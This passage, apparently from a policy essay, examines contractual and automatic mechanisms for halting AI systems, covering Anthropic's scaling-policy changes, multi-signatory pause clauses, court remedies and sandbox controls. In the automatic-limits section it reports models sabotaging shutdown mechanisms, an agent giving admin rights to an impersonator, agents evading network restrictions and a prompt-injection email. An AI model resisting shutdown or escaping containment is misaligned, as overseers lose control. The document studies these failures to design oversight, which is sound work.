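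Some lenders also seem to influence who runs the company. In the 2009 version of their paper, Nini and colleagues report that the chance that a company forces out its chief executive rises from about 1.5% a quarter before a violation to about 4% in the quarter after it. More companies also hire turnaround specialists. Lenders have no formal right to choose a borrower's managers, but a company that needs a waiver has reason to take their advice.

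A struggling company might cut investment and replace its chief executive without any pressure from a lender. Chava and Roberts, like Roberts and Sufi, therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares companies just beyond a covenant limit with companies just within it. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so a sudden difference between them probably comes from the lender's new power. Managers who adjust their accounts to stay within the limit could bias this comparison. Roberts and Sufi reply that lenders know the usual tricks and that controlling for unusual accruals hardly changes their estimates.

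The evidence on whether the borrower benefits is mixed. Nini and colleagues found that cash flow recovers after a violation and that shares beat comparable investments by about 5% a year in the following months. But the study of companies that narrowly avoided violations, discussed earlier, found that violations were costly for shareholders. A lender can improve a badly run company and still keep most of the gain.

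### Taking safety changes as payment

Lenders' waivers often include conditions that make the loan safer, such as lower spending and closer monitoring. The holder of an AI safety right could also attach safety conditions to a waiver. Suppose the developer grants a waiver only if the deployer removes the agent's access to the payroll and has a person check its logs. These changes cost the deployer 3, eliminate the developer's loss of 2, and reduce the outsiders' loss from 14 to 2.

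| Response to the breach | Deployer | Developer | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waiver for a payment of 5 | 3 | 3 | −14 | −8 |
| Waiver for safety changes | 5 | 0 | −2 | 3 |

A waiver with safety changes produces the best total, but the two companies would choose a paid waiver because together they earn 6 from it and only 5 from the one with safety changes. A third party reviewing waivers could correct this by approving only those whose conditions reduce the danger. Even with the safety changes, outsiders lose 2, so the third party would also have to consider whether outsiders should be compensated.

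Lenders bear much of the loss they are guarding against, so they don't need a third party to push them towards safer terms. A bank that waives a violation for too little in return may never get its money back. In the worked example, a breach causes a total loss of 16, of which the developer bears only 2 and outsiders bear the rest. Lenders' record of sensible waivers is therefore weak evidence that AI companies would be equally careful with a right that mainly protects other people.

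Covenants also differ in timing, because they usually give an early warning. Nini and colleagues found that the typical company reporting its first violation still had healthy cash flow, and that among violators with a credit rating, the typical rating implied about a 1% chance of missing a payment within a year. A lender can waive such a violation and still have time to intervene later. But by the time an agent opens the payroll, some of the harm may have happened. An AI trigger that worked like a covenant would go off earlier, for example when the agent first asks for a password it doesn't need, and most waivers of such a trigger might be harmless.

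A lender's bargaining power also depends on the borrower lacking a better alternative. Only 4% of the violators in Roberts and Sufi's sample ended their loan agreements. Similarly, a deployer that can switch models within a week has little reason to accept burdensome safety conditions, while one that would need four months may accept even conditions unrelated to safety.

### Why halts get harder over time

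Halting an AI system is more disruptive the more customers it has. Some of this disruption is a good reason for caution about halting, since a hospital may need the system to treat its patients. But the company also loses revenue, and it bears that loss itself, while much of the harm from continuing falls on others. If the lost revenue and the harm from continuing grow at the same rate, the right decision stays the same, but the company has a stronger financial incentive to make the wrong one.

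Penalties written for a small business can therefore fail once the business grows. Suppose a contract fines the companies 10 for an unapproved waiver, and they gain 6 from selling one. The fine deters the sale. If the business becomes ten times as large, the gain rises to 60 and the fine no longer deters it. A contract that sets the fine as a share of revenue avoids this problem.

Developers also commit to spending years ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that in the eleven months to August 2026 Anthropic agreed to buy up to \$517 billion of computing power, much of it over several years. A developer that halts its main product may still owe such payments, so it would lose income without saving much of the cost.

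Because of competitors, a halt can keep hurting a developer after it ends. A developer that stops for three months can repair its model, but customers who left may not come back, and a rival may by then have a better model. If a less careful rival released a similar system during the halt, the developer might also conclude that stopping achieved nothing. This argument is easy to abuse because any company with competitors can make it, but it was the main reason Anthropic gave for weakening its best-known safety promise.

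### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks at acceptable levels. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment.

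Anthropic argued in its new policy that the danger to society depends on what all leading developers do. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added three practical reasons. First, it had found its capability thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had moved more slowly than the company had hoped.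 Third, some of the safeguards required at higher levels might be impossible for a company to build alone.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the pledge was never absolute. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival, and the second allowed it whenever another developer was about to cross one of the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They also report an argument that the old policy discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A company has the same incentive to conceal a breach.

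Critics mainly object that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Governments and rivals would have believed a warning that came with a pause, because pausing would have hurt Anthropic, whereas a report in which Anthropic admitted a high risk would attract less attention. Critics also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. Some felt misled because Anthropic had let people believe that the pledge was firmer than it was.

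Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the change more favourably. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals. These additions do make the company more open, but they don't replace a promise to stop. Outsiders can learn from a risk report that a developer is continuing despite a danger, but the report doesn't give anyone the power to prevent it, as a right to halt would.

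Anthropic still promises in its policy to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, though it will delay only for as long as it believes the lead is significant. The second is when all its close competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. The contents page of version 3.4, from July 2026, still lists these competitor-related commitments. The commitments don't cover the most dangerous situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless.

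Anthropic decides in each case whether the conditions apply. The old pledge was weak in the same way as any right a company holds against itself, because the company could waive it without paying anyone or asking anyone's consent. If an outside body had held the right, Anthropic would have needed that body's agreement to waive it, and would probably have had to explain its reasons before the change instead of afterwards.

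Commercial pressure doesn't always prevent a delay. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. The company also moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and better protect its weights against theft. The chief executive acknowledged "costly delays", but the company's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

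The rise in the share price is evidence against the idea that investors always punish caution. But it is only one case, and share prices move for many reasons. Anthropic also chose the timing and said that no particular danger had prompted the six-week training delay. Investors might react differently if an outsider ordered an indefinite halt to a product already earning money.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay announcing the delay, Amodei says that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Anthropic's delay is voluntary, and the company remains free to end it. Amodei, its chief executive, still calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could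 build AI safely.

### Clauses that wait for enough signatories

Developers that fear stopping alone could sign a clause that takes effect only when enough others have signed. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose this arrangement for giving a supervisor the power to stop training and releases, and compare it to a treaty that binds no country until a set number have ratified it. Until the clause takes effect, each developer would publish the limits it intends to observe, so that the public could see if it crossed them.

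An example with five developers shows what such a clause can do about free riding. Suppose each developer that accepts the clause makes the industry safer, which is worth 1 to every developer, but loses 3 by accepting it. If all five sign, each gains 5 and loses 3, for a net gain of 2. But a developer that stays out while the other four sign gains 4 and loses nothing. With an ordinary contract, every developer would do better to stay out, so nobody would sign.

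A clause that takes effect only when all five have signed removes this temptation. A developer that refuses cancels the whole agreement and gets nothing, so each prefers to sign and gain 2. But this also gives each developer a veto. If one of them would lose 6 instead of 3 by accepting the clause, it would be worse off by 1 if it signed, and its refusal would leave the other four without an agreement.

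Lowering the requirement to four signatures solves that problem but allows some free riding again. The four willing developers would each gain 1 rather than nothing, while the fifth would gain 4 without accepting any limits. If all five were willing, each might wait, hoping to be the one left out. A deadline for signing would help, as would benefits reserved for signatories, such as cheaper insurance or access to government contracts.

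Who signs also matters more than how many sign. Four small developers could bring the clause into force without affecting the race. The contract should name the developers that must sign, or require signatories that together control a stated share of the industry's computing power. Either approach would still leave out developers in countries that won't take part, and people who modify models whose weights are already public.

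The clause also needs rules for withdrawal. If one developer withdraws and too few remain to meet the required number, the others may lose their obligations just as a dangerous model is ready for release. Requiring six months' notice would prevent those obligations from ending suddenly, and banning notice during a halt would stop a developer from withdrawing to escape the order.

Rivals have supervised one another by agreement in the past. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of New York's clearing house in the years before the Federal Reserve existed. If people began to doubt a member bank, the clearing house inspected it, and it suspended or expelled any bank that did not pass. This precedent is encouraging, but expulsion hurt banks because they needed the clearing house to settle payments with one another. AI developers share no comparable service, so a developer expelled from a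 safety agreement might welcome being free of its obligations.

Competition law may be a further obstacle, because competitors that agree to stop work can look like a cartel. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union mentions agreements that limit production or technical development. Safety isn't an automatic defence. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, although the association argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1999, however, the European Commission allowed an environmental agreement among washing machine manufacturers to stop making their least energy-efficient models.

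To lower the legal risk, developers should write the clause so that an independent body, not a committee of rivals, decides when a developer must stop and when it may restart. This would also prevent competitors from voting to keep a repaired model off the market. The developers shouldn't exchange prices or release dates, and they could ask the competition authorities for their view before signing.

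Limiting each halt to the developer that had the breach would also be legally safer. If one company's breach stopped all the others, the agreement would restrict the whole industry's output, which competition authorities would examine much more closely. A wider halt may sometimes be justified, because several developers' models can share the same weakness, but developers that want a clause allowing this would probably need a government to authorise it by law.

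## What courts and automatic mechanisms can enforce

Most disputes about a halt will reach a court or arbitrator after someone has stopped the system. If the freight company revokes its agent's passwords, the vendor can object, but the agent stays off while the dispute continues. There seems to be no reported court decision on a contractual halt of an AI system for safety reasons, though arbitrators may have decided such cases in private. The closest precedents concern access to websites and platforms.

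### Acting first and arguing later

Being able to block someone doesn't create a right to do so, as Perez shows with several American cases. LinkedIn blocked hiQ, which was collecting data from its site. hiQ won a preliminary order against the block, and an appeal court upheld that order twice. LinkedIn won only after more than five years, based on the wording of its user agreement. A written right to suspend access is therefore safer to rely on than the technical ability to block it.

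The holder normally has to prove that the clause's conditions for a halt were met. Suppose the log shows that the agent opened the payroll database, but one of the vendor's engineers was actually using the agent's account. If the clause allows suspension when "the log records access", the freight company acted within its rights and owes nothing. If the clause requires that "the agent accesses" the database, the suspension may breach the contract. The company would then owe the vendor's lost fees, less any costs the vendor saved. If the wrongful halt was serious enough, the vendor could also end the contract and claim its losses for the remaining term.

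Even a broad clause doesn't allow a customer to halt a system for any reason. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a party with a contractual discretion must consider the relevant matters and reach a rational decision. English courts are less willing to limit a plain right to terminate in this way. American contract law implies a duty of good faith, but that duty can't override an express term. In either country, written reasons from the day of the halt would help the customer's case, and an email showing that it had found a cheaper supplier the day before would weaken it.

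### Getting the system back

A customer that can't wait for a final ruling can ask a court for an interim injunction, a temporary order to restore the service. American federal courts consider whether the customer is likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that money can't repair, which side would suffer more, and the public interest. English courts ask whether there is a serious issue to decide, whether damages would be adequate, and where the balance of convenience lies. The customer usually has to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to have been wrongly granted. A judge is unlikely to order a system restarted when there is credible evidence that it endangers other people.

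A liability cap can help a customer get an urgent court order against a suspension. In *AB v CD* (2014), a dispute over a licence for an online marketplace, the English Court of Appeal held that damages may be inadequate if the contract prevents the applicant from recovering its real loss. Delay weakens the customer's case. Techdirt reports that a judge refused xAI an urgent order against a Minnesota law partly because the company had waited nearly three months to ask. That case concerned a statute, but a customer that tolerates a suspension for weeks would have similar trouble claiming urgency.

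A customer that wins an injunction may not get back the service it had. Perez recounts that after a court ordered Apple to let app developers link to outside payment pages, Apple charged a commission on purchases made through those links and added a warning screen designed to deter buyers. The court held Apple in contempt, but the US Supreme Court has agreed to consider whether a party can be in contempt for violating only the "spirit" of an order. An order to restore an AI service should therefore specify the model, its speed and its features.

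A holder that loses in court can also order another halt. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a court blocked the US government's six-month ban on deepwater drilling. The government withdrew the ban and issued another with the same effect. An appeal court held that the government was not in contempt because the injunction covered only the first ban. A contract can prevent this by barring a second halt based on the same evidence.

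Arbitration can be faster than the standard terms discussed earlier suggest. The London Court of International Arbitration requires an emergency arbitrator to decide within 14 days of appointment, though a halt costing \$2,000 a day would still cost the freight company \$28,000 in that time. Under British construction law, an adjudicator normally decides within 28 days, and both sides must comply with the decision until a court or arbitrator finally settles the dispute. An AI contract could use this process with a five-day limit.

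### Caps and penalties

Courts generally enforce liability caps between businesses, with some exceptions. California's Supreme Court held in 2025 that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury, although it can still limit them for an ordinary breach of contract. English law requires caps in many standard-form contracts to be reasonable, but exempts some international ones.

The rule against penalties makes it harder to punish concealment. The earlier reporting example needed an added penalty of 24, an amount based on the chance of getting caught rather than the customer's loss. American courts might reject that penalty, because they usually enforce an agreed sum only if it is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss. English courts have been more flexible since *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015). They now consider whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest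 in performance, and an interest in prompt warnings of danger is probably legitimate. French judges can reduce a penalty that is manifestly excessive.

The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing that the vendor earns a bonus for each year in which an evaluator confirms that it reported its breaches. A vendor that conceals a breach would then lose the bonus instead of owing a fine.

### Gaps that drafting cannot close

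The drivers whose records are in the payroll database usually can't enforce the freight company's contract. English law lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract says so, or if the term is meant to benefit that person and the parties haven't excluded the right. American courts ask whether the parties intended to benefit the outsider. The two companies have little reason to name the drivers as beneficiaries, because doing so would make it harder to settle a breach privately.

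The drivers may still have claims for negligence or under privacy law, but usually only after the leak. Of the 41 court-ordered stops in Perez's incident study, 13 rested on private-law claims such as contract or tort, and 28 rested on public law, including constitutional and human-rights law.

A developer that signed the contract can also move a training run to a foreign subsidiary that did not. The holder may then have a claim for damages but no right to stop the run. The contract can require affiliates to sign and forbid moving the weights without notice, but someone still has to enforce those promises abroad. Courts differ on whether their orders should apply worldwide. Perez notes that Canada's Supreme Court upheld a worldwide order to remove search results, while the EU's Court of Justice declined to require worldwide removal in another case.

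It is hard to confirm that a company has obeyed an order. When the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete models built with improperly collected face data, the agency relied on the company's own sworn statement that it had complied. Model weights are quick to copy, and further training can make a copy hard to recognise.

Insolvency may also interrupt the right. American bankruptcy law generally prevents a business partner from terminating a bankrupt company's contract without the court's permission. The bankrupt company can also reject the contract, often leaving the holder of the right with a claim for money that is only partly paid. In England, once a customer enters insolvency proceedings, a supplier generally can't terminate for an earlier breach unless the court or the people running the proceedings agree. A supplier that waives a breach and plans to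 act later may therefore be unable to. A customer that controls its AI agent's passwords is less exposed, because it can withdraw access to its own systems without ending the contract.

### When a government orders the halt

A government can override a contract in either direction. During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make the company supply its model without restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California*. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that a judge later barred the government from enforcing its measures against the company but did not require the government to use Anthropic's products.

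Private contracts more often have to deal with an order to stop. Terms.Law, a commentary service by a California attorney, argues that the 19-day withdrawal of Fable 5 exposed a gap in ordinary software contracts. The vendor can say that a legally required suspension isn't an outage, and the customer can answer that the force majeure clause, which excuses failures beyond a party's control, lists wars and earthquakes but not regulatory action.

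Terms.Law proposes a compromise in which the order excuses the vendor from damages, but the days without service count towards the customer's right to leave with a refund, and the fee stops after a stated period. If the freight company's \$1,500 daily fee stopped after five days, then in a 19-day suspension the company would pay \$7,500 in fees and \$38,000 for temporary dispatchers, and the vendor would lose \$21,000 in fees. Both sides would lose money, so the vendor has a reason to arrange a substitute model and the customer has a reason to rehearse its fallback.

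The contract can define the service by what it does instead of naming a model, so that the vendor must supply a replacement of a stated quality if one model becomes unavailable. A company that resells AI features should match its promises to customers to those its supplier makes to it. Otherwise it may owe customers damages for a suspension for which its supplier owes it nothing.

This compromise fits an order that neither party caused, but it is too generous to a vendor whose own safety breach prompted the order. The contract should require that vendor to stop charging immediately and pay for the transition. The contract should also cover official requests as well as legal orders. Perez notes that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under voluntary agreements. A clause that excuses only "legal orders" might not protect a supplier that does the same. It also would not clearly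 cover a supplier that cuts off everyone in response to an order not to serve foreigners.

### Limits that take effect automatically

Some limits can take effect without anyone deciding to use them. The freight company could issue the agent a password that expires every 15 minutes and renew it only while the logs keep arriving. If the logs stop, the agent loses access within 15 minutes. A daily spending limit would limit how much the agent could spend on bad bookings in a day. If the logs record an attempt to open the payroll, the system could automatically restrict the agent to viewing existing bookings.

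These controls must operate outside the agent. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. The tests were artificial, so they show that sabotage is possible but not how often it happens in ordinary use. An agent can also obey the wrong person. One agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. An automatic stop therefore needs to verify who sent the command.

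### Proof-Carrying Contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes checking every action before it happens. Its example is a travel agency's AI agent that arranges a family's trip on a budget of €2,000.

1. The parties write the limits in a formal language and agree on models of what each tool can do. They also set a goal and a deadline.
2. The agent runs inside the "Airlock", a sandbox that holds the agency's €300 payment and the family's passport. The agent can reach the outside world only through the agreed tools.
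3. For each action, the agent submits a request and a mathematical proof that the action will keep within the limits.
4. The Airlock works out for itself what the agent has to prove and checks the proof. It carries out the action if the proof is correct and otherwise returns an error.
5. When the agent proves that it has met the goal, the Airlock releases the payment without asking the family. If the deadline comes first, it ends the contract and refunds them.

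In its simplest form, the statement that the agent must prove for an action $i$ is

$$\forall s:\; \bigl(\mathrm{View}(s)=v \wedge C(s)\bigr) \Rightarrow \bigl(\exists s'\,D(i,s,s')\bigr) \wedge \bigl(\forall s'\,D(i,s,s') \Rightarrow C(s')\bigr).$$

Here $s$ is a possible state of the records while the contract is running, $v$ is what the agent can see, and $C$ is the set of limits. $D(i,s,s')$ means that, according to the tool's model, the action could lead from $s$ to $s'$. In every state the agent can't rule out, the model must cover the action, and every possible result must respect the limits. Because conditions may change while the agent prepares its proof, the full version also requires the proof to remain valid for a set number of the Airlock's own steps.

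If the agent has already committed €900, it can prove that a booking capped at €1,100 stays within the budget, but not one capped at €1,200. If a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to a stranger, the agent can't prove that the stranger is an approved recipient, so the Airlock blocks the action without having to detect that the email is malicious.

The guarantee holds even for a malicious agent, but it depends on assumptions about everything around the agent.

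| Claim | Basis | How the protection could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The records always stay within the limits | Proved, if the checker is sound, the tool models cover every effect, the contract starts and runs between actions within its limits, and the Airlock runs as specified | A tool has an effect that its model omits |
| The records describe the world correctly | Assumed, with support from evidence about each service | A hotel charges a fee that never reaches the records |
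| The limits provide the protection the parties want | Provable for a stated protection, but the parties must choose the right one | The contract requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates |
| The agent has no other way to act | Assumed, with support from the sandbox | The agent finds an unguarded network connection |

The last assumption is hard to meet, since OpenAI's agents got around the network restrictions meant to contain them. Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their mathematics by computer but leave practical evaluation to future work. The Airlock also refuses a safe action if the agent fails to find a proof for it.

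For a vague standard, such as whether a hotel suits a family, the parties appoint an "expert", which may be an AI model with a fixed prompt. The Airlock treats the expert's recorded verdict as final, so the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better answer. This makes the standard enforceable, but the verdict may still be wrong, because a hotel could write its description to get a favorable one. The Airlock could also enforce an agreement that harms outsiders. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest requiring extra approval or disclosure for some contracts.

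### Authority limited by financial exposure

An insurance-based scheme limits an agent's authority by the losses the agent could cause. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, describes software that sets a conservative price on each risky action by comparing it with a safe alternative fixed in advance. The software allows the action only if a reserve covers the price, which it then deducts from the reserve. If the reserve is \$5,000 and each risky action costs \$1,800, the agent can take two. A third would exceed the remaining \$1,400, so the software substitutes the safe alternative.

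Chen sorts actions into seven classes. Reading data, adding records and making small payments go ahead without using the reserve. For the other four, the safe alternatives are:

- a preview of the change, for an action that alters existing data reversibly;
- a log entry describing the proposal, for an irreversible deletion;
- a draft for a person to approve, for a large payment;
- referral to a person, for a commitment to someone outside the system.

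The limit that separates small payments from large ones stays fixed, so a bigger reserve can't turn a large refund into a small one.

The classes fit the freight company's agent badly. Booking a lorry commits an outside haulier, so each booking would draw on the reserve or go to a dispatcher. Opening the payroll changes nothing in the database, so it would count as reading, which has a separate limit and does not draw on the reserve. Financial exposure measures harm to privacy poorly unless the contract adds a rule for confidential data.

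Chen tested the scheme on database changes, customer refunds, and recorded retail and airline tasks. The reserve needed to release half of the agent's authority ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, a 22-fold difference, so a reserve that suits one business may be useless in another. In a live database test with three AI models, the scheme prevented all losses at a low reserve. But the scheme blocks most risky actions when the reserve is low, so the test is a poor measure of how well it separates dangerous actions from useful ones.

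### Choosing between the two routes

| | Court or arbitrator | Automatic control |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days for emergency relief, months or years for a final ruling | Usually seconds or minutes |
| Typical error | Acts too late, or misunderstands technical evidence | Repeats a mistake in the rule or the records every time |
| Appeal | Available, with reasons and evidence from both sides | None, unless the contract adds one |
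| Vague safety standards | Can weigh context and competing evidence | Needs a precise substitute or an appointed expert |

Automatic control works best for imposing a brief restriction after a recorded event, such as removing database access when the agent opens a forbidden file. It is much less suited to deciding whether a model poses an "unreasonable risk". If it relies on a statistical monitor, it will also act on every false alarm.

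The contract should therefore let a person review an automatic restriction within a day or two, and require the records needed for the review to be kept. A reviewer can easily restore a password, but money is harder to recover. If a booking service wrongly reports that a room is confirmed, the proof is still valid, so the Airlock releases the €300. The family would then have to ask the agency to return the money and, if the agency refused, go to court.
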